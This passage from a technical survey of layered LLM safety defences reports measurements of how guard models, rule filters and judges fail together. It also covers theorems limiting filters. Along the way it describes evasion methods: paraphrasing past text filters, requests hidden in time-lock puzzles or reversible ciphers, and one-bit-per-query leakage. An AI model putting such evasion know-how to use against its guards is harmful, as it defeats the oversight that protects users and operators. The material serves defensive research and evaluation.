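The full stack let through too few attacks for a useful comparison. Without the guard model, combining six layers lowered the attack's success rate by about 7 percentage points compared with the strongest layer alone, rather than the predicted 17. The researchers also tested four pairs of layers, and no pair did better than its stronger layer alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between the layers. At least part of it probably has a different cause. The two text filters almost never blocked anything, so they had little opportunity to interact, yet their prediction was also 7 points too low. The prediction counts a request only if separate searches against both layers succeed, and any search can fail by chance. By the formula, two runs against the undefended model would both succeed on only

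$$0.74^2 + 0.62\times0.74\times0.26 \approx 67\%$$

of requests, although each run succeeds on 74%. This is a gap of 7 points with no layers present. The measured rate is still the one to trust, but the gap alone doesn't show that the layers weaken each other.

Interactions between layers better explain the false refusals. The researchers tested each layer separately on 100 harmless prompts, and 60 were refused with at least one layer. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused alone. Both the refusal prompt and the vote change how the model responds, so their effects can add up. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused 398.

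The guard model alone let through 3% of attacks and refused 26% of the 100 harmless prompts. Adding six more layers raised refusals of harmless prompts to 83%, while the reduction in successful attacks was too small to distinguish from chance.

The guard model, the only layer that looked worth keeping in these results, did much worse against a second attack that could also reword the request itself. This attack got past the guard on 19% of attempts, although it typically tried only 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the first attack. With no defence, it succeeded 22% of the time. The guard therefore seems to have stopped few of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate searches.

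Stronger systems are harder to measure. On Llama-2, the first attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests with no defence, and the three control correlations ranged from 0.171 to 0.504. The first two control runs gave a single correlation of 0.504, which no pair of layers exceeded, but this apparently clear result did not hold after the third run. Having too few prompts can also be a problem, because if two layers with failure rates of 2% and 3% fail independently, only about one prompt in 1,700 gets past both.

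### Two model judges, or a judge and a set of rules

The safeguards on Vicuna dealt with jailbreaks. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) studied layers that check an agent's proposed actions, using 1,119 labelled examples, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. The main comparison covered four language models acting as judges and a layer of 174 rules that search an action's text for known patterns.

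| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| The rules and one Claude judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

Yang converts these results into "multiplication-equivalent layers", which is the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate. For the two Claude judges, this is the $n$ that makes $(59/560)^n$ equal to $29/560$, since each judge missed 59 actions:

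$$n = \frac{\ln(29/560)}{\ln(59/560)} \approx 1.32.$$

The two judges are therefore equivalent to about one and a third independent layers. If a pair's miss rates differ, the calculation uses their geometric mean, $\sqrt{p_1p_2}$, which gives 2.06 for the rules paired with the Claude judge. The measure describes only how far failures overlap, so two independent layers that each miss 90% of dangerous actions score 2, even though together they let through 81% of them.

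Across all pairs, two judges were worth 1.21 to 1.57 layers, while the rules paired with one judge were worth 1.80 to 2.13. Using judges from different companies made little difference. Pairing a DeepSeek model with the other judges gave 1.31 to 1.43 layers, based on two of the three collections of actions. The judges may share blind spots, or some actions may be hard for any language model to assess. Yang could not separate these explanations, because the share of the overlap attributed to difficulty ranged from 32% to 62% depending on the method of calculation.

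The result for the rules is encouraging, but it does not establish independence. There were only seven joint misses, so the 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang's planned statistical tests for independence also did not succeed. On another team's collection of risky commands, where every layer missed most cases, the rules' and judges' misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

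More importantly, no attacker adapted to the layers in this study. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The joint miss rate would then rise from 1.3% to at least the judge's miss rate on such actions. That rate would be 10.5% if the actions were as hard for the judge as the test cases. An attacker who also adapted to the judge could raise the joint miss rate further.

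Simple rewording can weaken text-matching rules. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested a text-matching filter on small simulated services. Paraphrasing the attacks lowered the filter's block rate by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and 25 points for attempts to extract the system prompt. Paraphrasing didn't affect limits on the size and frequency of requests, since they don't depend on wording.

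A layer's own accuracy is also a poor guide to what it adds. Yang tried an extra set of rules that cut the rule layer's miss rate by at least a fifth. But the extra rules caught no dangerous action that any group of three judges had missed, so including them in a stack with three of those judges would have added no protection on these examples.

### How correlated layers can still help

Adding the second Claude judge cut the miss rate from 10.5% to 5.2%. That is well above the 1.1% expected if the judges failed independently, but halving the number of missed actions may well be worth the cost of running another judge. A second layer helps whenever it stops some of the attacks that the first one misses, even if the two fail together more often than they would by chance.

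*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this from an online game in which players try to get a secret password from a chatbot. Three of the game's levels each add a different layer: a check for particular strings of text, a language model that looks for attacks, or a detailed system prompt. The team sent the last prompt from each player's session on these levels to all three layers. Only 14.5% of the prompts were blocked by every layer, whereas 87% were blocked by at least one.

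These figures probably make the layers look more complementary than they are. The team first removed prompts that a weaker system prompt already blocked, and all three layers might have caught many of those. Each player also tried to beat only one layer at a time, so the prompts were not adapted to the other two.

The game also had a level that combined the three layers. Of the players who had beaten all three separately, 2.9% to 6.4% went on to beat the combination, depending on the chatbot's task. Some of the others may have given up before making a serious attempt. When the team counted sessions on the combined level instead, the success rate was as high as 42% in one configuration. The combination clearly made the game harder, but these figures don't show precisely how much.

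The benefit again came with false refusals. When any single layer could block a prompt, the system refused 38% of 60 harmless prompts written to look suspicious. Requiring all three layers to agree lowered that to about 1%, but would have blocked only about 15% of the attack prompts.

Layers can also help over a series of attempts. Pfister and colleagues examined sessions in which the winning prompt got past every layer. Many of the players in these sessions had set off a layer earlier, and ending a session after three flagged prompts would have stopped 75% of them. This limit would also lock out some honest users, and an attacker could avoid it by opening new accounts.

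The results differ from those for the seven-safeguard stack partly because each of Gandalf's three layers blocked some prompts that the others missed. Most of the safeguards on Vicuna blocked almost nothing that the attack produced, so adding them could not help much, however different their designs were.

### A procedure for measuring a stack

A developer deciding whether to add a layer could do the following:

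1. Define a failure before testing. One of Yang's judges often referred actions to a human reviewer. Its miss rate was 1.4% if these referrals counted as caught and 9.8% if they did not. If no reviewer is available, they should count as misses.
2. Send the same attack prompts to each layer and to the undefended model. Record the joint failures, calculate $\rho$, and check how many prompts each layer stops that would otherwise have succeeded.
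3. Run the same attack against the undefended model at least three times with different random seeds. If layers attacked separately are no more correlated than these control runs, the result is not evidence of a shared weakness.
4. Attack the whole stack, with its layers in the order in which they will run, using attacks that take every layer into account. Repeat this without the new layer, allowing the same number of attempts. The difference between the two success rates is the best estimate of what the layer adds.
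5. Repeat the tests with at least one attack that can change something different, such as the wording of the request instead of only the text around it. Report each result separately, because an average could hide an attack that nearly always works.
6. Run the complete stack on harmless prompts that resemble its real traffic, and count the refusals. Adding up the refusals of separate layers is not enough.
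7. Record the version of every model on every call. In Yang's study, 50 of the 112 batches meant for one judge went to a different version of the model, usually without any other sign of the change.

These figures apply only to the attacks tested. A new attack can change both layers' failure rates and $\rho$ at the same time, as the guard model's rise from 3% to 19% suggests.

The attacks that get through layered defences may be the ones nobody anticipated. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), a stack of four defences reduced the success rate of prompt injections from 31.2% to 4.2%, but some of the injections that still worked had previously unseen structures. If one layer has a certificate that covers such an attack, the worst-case bound from the last section still applies, but measurements of $\rho$ on other attacks cannot replace that certificate.

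| Part | Joint failures on a random sample | An attack on the whole stack |
|---|---|---|
| Property | At least one layer stops the attack | The stack stops the attack |
| Threat set | A random draw from the collection that supplied the test | Only the prompts that the testers tried |
| Attacker's knowledge | Anything, if the attacker does not use it to choose the prompt | Whatever the testers knew and used |
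| Strength | An upper bound on the joint failure rate, with 95% confidence | A measured success rate, with no bound for other attacks |
| Trusted parts | Independent sampling, the judge of success, and unchanged layers | The judge of success, and a deployed stack identical to the tested one |

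## Theorems that rule out some guarantees

When attacks get past a stack of defences, a better filter might stop them, or it may be that no filter could. Several theorems prove that no defence can provide particular guarantees. Each theorem holds only under certain conditions, so it does not rule out a defence that violates one of them.

### The Defense Trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study defences that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. Let $f(x)$ be the risk of the model's response to prompt $x$, and call a prompt safe if $f(x)$ is below a threshold $\tau$. A rewriter $D$ turns each prompt into another prompt. They prove that no rewriter can have all three of these properties:

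1. It is continuous, which means roughly that very similar prompts get very similar rewrites.
2. It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
3. It is complete, which means that $f(D(x)) < \tau$ for every prompt $x$.

The theorem assumes that risk also changes continuously, that some prompts lie below the threshold and others above it, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it is all in one piece. (It also needs a mild technical condition that any space with a notion of distance meets.)

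Suppose, for example, that the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, with risk $f(x)=x$ and a threshold of 0.5. The rewriter $D$ must leave 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged. These numbers approach 0.5 and $D$ is continuous, so $D(0.5)$ must be 0.5. The rewritten prompt therefore still has a risk of 0.5, which is not below the threshold.

The general proof works the same way. If a continuous rewriter leaves a sequence of prompts unchanged, it also leaves their limit unchanged. In a connected space, some sequence of safe prompts must have a limit that is not safe, since otherwise the safe prompts would form a separate piece. That limit lies exactly on the threshold, and the rewriter cannot change it.

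Any two of the three properties can hold together. A rewriter that replaces every prompt at or above 0.5 with 0 is complete and leaves safe prompts alone, but it is discontinuous at 0.5. A rewriter that replaces every prompt with 0 is continuous and complete, but it is useless because it replaces safe prompts too.

The theorem may constrain the developer very little. A rewriter that leaves prompts up to 0.5 unchanged and turns every higher $x$ into $1-x$ is continuous and makes every prompt safe except 0.5. Another rewriter replaces every prompt above 0.45 with 0.45. It is continuous and complete, and it changes the risk of a safe prompt by less than 0.05.

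Bhatt and colleagues prove a version for rewriters that may change the risk of safe prompts by up to $\varepsilon$. In this version, some prompt still has a risk of at least $\tau-\varepsilon$ after rewriting. They say the impossibility survives this relaxation, but with $\tau=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$ the theorem guarantees only that some rewritten prompt has a risk of at least 0.45, and a prompt with a risk of 0.45 is safe.

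Continuity is a bigger problem when safe prompts lie on both sides of unsafe ones. Suppose each prompt is a number, and prompts below 0.3 and above 0.7 are safe while those in between are unsafe. A continuous rewriter that leaves both safe regions unchanged must output every value between 0.3 and 0.7, so it turns some prompt into 0.5, which is unsafe. A filter that can refuse avoids this problem because it doesn't have to be continuous.

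### The stronger versions

Bhatt and colleagues also prove results that cover more than a single prompt. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the risk, $K$ that of the rewriter, and $d$ the distance from a prompt $x$ to the unchanged prompt on the threshold. Then

$$f(D(x)) \ge \tau - LKd.$$

Near that prompt, the rewriter can lower the risk only slightly below the threshold. In the example, the rewriter that uses $1-x$ has $L=K=1$ and turns 0.6 into 0.4, which is still safe and is the lowest risk the formula allows.

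Only the strongest version shows that clearly unsafe prompts remain. It uses a further quantity, $\ell$, which is the most that the risk changes per unit of distance when the rewriter moves a prompt. The rewriter can move $x$ by at most $(K+1)d$, so it can lower the risk by at most $\ell(K+1)d$. Every prompt with

$$f(x) > \tau + \ell(K+1)d$$

therefore stays unsafe. For any prompt to meet this condition, the risk must rise steeply in some direction while the rewriter moves prompts in directions where the risk changes slowly. A rewriter that moves even one prompt in the steepest direction can have $\ell = L$, and then no prompt meets the condition. The theorem thus applies to rewriters that are inefficient at lowering risk.

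The experiments reflect this limitation. Bhatt and colleagues measured GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses at 82 points on a grid that sorted prompts by how indirect they were and how much authority they claimed. In the main test, the "rewriter" left every prompt unchanged, so the unsafe ones necessarily stayed unsafe. They then designed a rewriter that moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction that lowers risk. The theorem predicted that three points would stay unsafe, and all three did, along with 65 others. Rewriters that could move a prompt by up to eight grid steps left no unsafe points, but they are discontinuous, so the theorem does not cover them.

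### Real prompts and real filters

Real prompts are sequences of discrete tokens, so they do not form a connected space. Bhatt and colleagues reply that one can fill the gaps, because any finite set of measured risks fits some continuous risk function on a connected space. But the prompt on the threshold may then lie in a gap, where it does not correspond to any real prompt. If the only real prompts in the example are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the rewriter that uses $1-x$ makes all of them safe.

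The discrete theorem avoids this problem. On a finite set of prompts, a rewriter that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe must turn two different prompts into the same one. If it turns an unsafe prompt $u$ into a safe prompt $s$, it also leaves $s$ unchanged, so both become $s$. This is hardly a drawback, since a filter that replaces every unsafe prompt with "Hello" does the same. But the rest of the system can't distinguish a rewritten attack from a prompt that was originally "Hello", so logging and attack detection have to come before the rewriting.

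*The Defense Trilemma* lists classifiers that block prompts above a threshold among its exceptions, along with blocklists, output filters and human review, although its introduction includes classifiers that flag prompts among the defences it concerns. A classifier with a threshold can treat two nearly identical prompts differently. The trilemma therefore does not limit erase-and-check, runtime monitors or guard models that refuse prompts. It usually does not apply to paraphrasing defences either, because they change safe prompts as well as unsafe ones.

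Bhatt and colleagues checked their theory in the proof checker Lean 4, in about 360 theorems. mbhatt1's *Geometric Limits of Defense Design* describes a version with about 300 theorems and reports that the code has no unproved steps and uses only Lean's standard axioms. These checks cover the deductions, but not whether a real model's risk is continuous or whether any product meets the theorem's conditions. Lean also accepted an earlier form of the strongest theorem, which used $L$ in place of $\ell$ and so had a condition that no prompt can meet.

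### Small filters around powerful models

A filter that refuses can still fail because it has too little computing power. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider a filter that is much faster than the model it protects and has no access to the model's weights, though its developers may query the model while training the filter. They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for which no filter of this kind can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

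The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic way to seal a message quickly so that opening it takes a set amount of computation that extra processors cannot speed up. An attacker could hide a sealed harmful request in a prompt that looks like an innocent one. A model with enough time opens the puzzle and follows the request. A much faster filter that could tell these prompts from innocent ones would break the puzzle's security, which the theorem assumes is impossible. So if the filter passes 99.9% of innocent prompts, it must also pass about 99.9% of these harmful ones.

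The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. More importantly, it requires a model that looks for these puzzles and solves them. Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour may be contrived, but answer that contrived weaknesses have caused real losses before, as in 2016, when an attacker stole over $60 million in cryptocurrency through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. That is a good reason to take the result seriously, but it still holds only for some models and has not been proved for all of them.

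They prove similar results for other defences:

- If the model's maker has given the attacker a secret key, or published a suitable public one, even a filter slower than the model can fail. This matters to a company that runs a model from a supplier it does not trust.
- An output filter can fail in the same way if recognising harm takes more computation than the filter can do. In the proof, an output counts as harmful because of something sealed inside it. Ball and colleagues note that where harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is easy to build.
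- A filter that edits prompts can fail if a watermark (a hidden statistical mark in a text) could survive the same edits, because a concealed request could then survive them too.

The theorem rules out any guarantee that one small guard model catches every harmful prompt regardless of which model it protects. It doesn't give a miss rate for a particular guard and model, and an attacker has no reason to send such puzzles to a model that cannot open them. But a gap in ability can cause failures even without cryptography. For example, a guard has little chance of recognising a harmful request in a language that only the protected model can read. A developer should test the guard on every language and format that the model handles, and refuse inputs in any that the guard cannot read. Letting the model think for longer made it more robust in some of the tests by Zaremba and colleagues, but it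 also widens the gap in computation between the model and its guard.

One way to avoid the theorem is to give the filter as much computation as the model. Ball and colleagues object to the amount of computation this requires and ask who would check the filter. Another way is to accept only a short list of approved prompts, which leaves no room to conceal anything. An activation probe also falls outside the theorem because it uses the results of the model's own computation, but this does not prove that the probe works.

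### Judging what an output means

Some policies are impossible to enforce exactly, even with unlimited computing power. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem (1953) to filters that judge what a program would do. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does.

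If a filter could always tell whether a program would ever delete a file, it could also be used to tell whether any program $Q$ eventually finishes. Given $Q$, we could write a new program that simulates $Q$ without touching any files and then deletes one. The new program deletes a file exactly when $Q$ finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it finishes, so no such filter can exist.

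*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers a model that can produce any finite text. It proves that a guard can avoid both missed outputs and false refusals exactly when some algorithm can decide which outputs the policy forbids. If no algorithm can, every guard that blocks all forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

"Infinitely many" may still mean very few in practice. Suppose the model's outputs follow a fixed distribution, and take a finite list of outputs that covers more than 99.9% of the probability. A guard could pass the permitted outputs on the list and block everything else. It would never pass a forbidden output, and would wrongly block a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. No single algorithm can sort every such list correctly, but that doesn't prevent someone from sorting a particular one.

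The theorem does not rule out exact enforcement in several cases. A guard can enforce a list of banned phrases exactly. It can also decide whether a program deletes a file within its first million steps by running it for a million steps in isolation. A runtime monitor that sees every action and can block it enforces a ban on file deletion exactly, because it doesn't have to predict what the program will do.

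If outputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so a table with the right verdict for each exists in principle. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem therefore doesn't apply to real systems, and they prove a separate result for bounded outputs. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible disguise, such as a cipher, to its answer, and that the filter must forbid a disguised text whenever the original is forbidden and the user can undo the disguise. Under these assumptions, a filter that has no information about which disguises the user can undo must forbid either everything or nothing.

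The proof takes a forbidden text $y$ and a permitted text $p$. Some reversible disguise swaps the two, so $p$ might be $y$ in disguise, and the filter must forbid $p$. The same argument works for every permitted text.

This does not contradict the result about finite tables, because the policies differ. Amer and colleagues assume a fixed set of forbidden texts, whereas for Glukhov and colleagues a text's status depends on what the recipient can decode. The proof also allows disguises that are useless to an attacker, since someone who must know $y$ to choose the disguise learns nothing from $p$. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker would need a disguise that works without knowing the answer. They also state that the result does not apply to a filter that reads the prompt together with the answer, such as the single classifier described by Cunningham and colleagues. Such a filter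 may receive the instruction to disguise the answer, though it can still misclassify it.

A developer could go further and allow only a few pre-approved answers, but the model can still leak one bit per query by choosing between two of them. At eight bits per character, an attacker would need 8,000 queries to extract a 1,000-character text, if the model complied each time. A limit on queries therefore restricts this kind of leak even when the filter cannot detect it.

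### Behaviour that training leaves behind

The remaining theorem concerns the model itself. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask whether training can make a bad behaviour so rare that no prompt brings it back. They write the probabilities that the model gives to texts, before any prompt, as a mixture:

$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+.$$

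Here $\mathbb{P}_-$ is a badly behaved component, $\mathbb{P}_+$ is a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of $\mathbb{P}_-$. Each sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and +1, and sentences from $\mathbb{P}_-$ score at most $\gamma < 0$ on average. By the theorem, if $\alpha > 0$ and the components remain different enough, then for every $\varepsilon > 0$ some prompt lowers the model's average score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$.

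A prompt acts as evidence about which component is generating the text. If a sentence is ten times as likely under $\mathbb{P}_-$ as under $\mathbb{P}_+$, adding it to the prompt multiplies the odds of the bad component by ten. If $\alpha$ is one in a million, six such sentences make the components about equally likely, and nine give the bad one a weight of 99.9%. If training makes $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs only three more sentences to reach the same weight.

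Under somewhat stronger assumptions, Wolf and colleagues show that a protective system prompt only means the attacker needs a longer text, which can be spread over a conversation. Choosing the best-behaved of several answers does not guarantee good behaviour either, because nearly all the answers may come from the bad component.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the components remain different, which means that each further sentence must keep providing evidence, on average, however long the text already is. This assumption would fail for a model that never treats a user's words as evidence about how it should answer. Wolf and colleagues found some support for their assumptions in experiments on the LLaMA models, but those models are now old, and the assumptions may not fit newer ones.

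The theorem also assumes that the prompt can be as long as necessary. If each sentence can multiply the odds by at most ten, and the attacker gets only five sentences in the whole conversation, a component that starts with a weight of one in a million can reach only about 9%. The theorem would also not apply if the behaviour were removed completely, making $\alpha$ zero, but no clean test can confirm that $\alpha$ is zero.

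A defence around the model can also avoid the limit set by Wolf and colleagues' theorem. Domain certification, for example, provides a bound that holds for every prompt. The theorem still applies to the model inside the defence, which may write an unwanted answer every time without the system ever returning it.

### Checking a proposed guarantee

A developer can check whether a theorem rules out a guarantee by writing the guarantee in its five parts and comparing it with the promises below. If none matches, the guarantee may still be false and needs its own proof. If one matches, the developer has to give up some usefulness, narrow the scope, use more computation or guarantee a different kind of property.

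| Promise | What rules it out | What to give up |
|---|---|---|
| A continuous rewriter makes every prompt safe and changes no safe prompt | The Defense Trilemma | Usefulness: change or refuse some borderline prompts |
| A fast guard catches every harmful prompt, whatever model it protects | The theorem based on time-lock puzzles | Cost: match the model's computation. Scope: accept only a short list of prompts |
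| A filter blocks every program that would do harm and passes all the others | Rice's theorem | Usefulness: refuse any program that the filter cannot prove harmless |
| An output filter stops forbidden content in every disguise that a user might undo | The theorem on reversible disguises | Kind of property: forbid a fixed set of texts |
| Training makes a behaviour so rare that no prompt brings it back | The theorem on mixtures | Scope: limit the total length of the conversation |
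| A filter flags a given request with up to 20 tokens added at the end | Nothing | Nothing more, because the scope is already narrow |
| No email leaves after an untrusted read | Nothing | Nothing more, because the property concerns actions |

Suppose a vendor claims that its filter blocks every program from a coding assistant that would delete a customer's files, and never blocks a harmless one. Rice's theorem rules this out if the filter must handle any program, running for any length of time. The vendor could instead refuse every program that the filter cannot prove harmless, but this would frustrate programmers by blocking some harmless programs. It could accept only programs that stop within a fixed number of steps, and first run each one in isolation on the same inputs it will receive in use. Or it could run the programs under a monitor that denies every request to delete a file. The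 monitor doesn't have to predict what a program will do, and it blocks no harmless program, but it would not stop a program from overwriting the files with blanks unless the vendor had forbidden that too.
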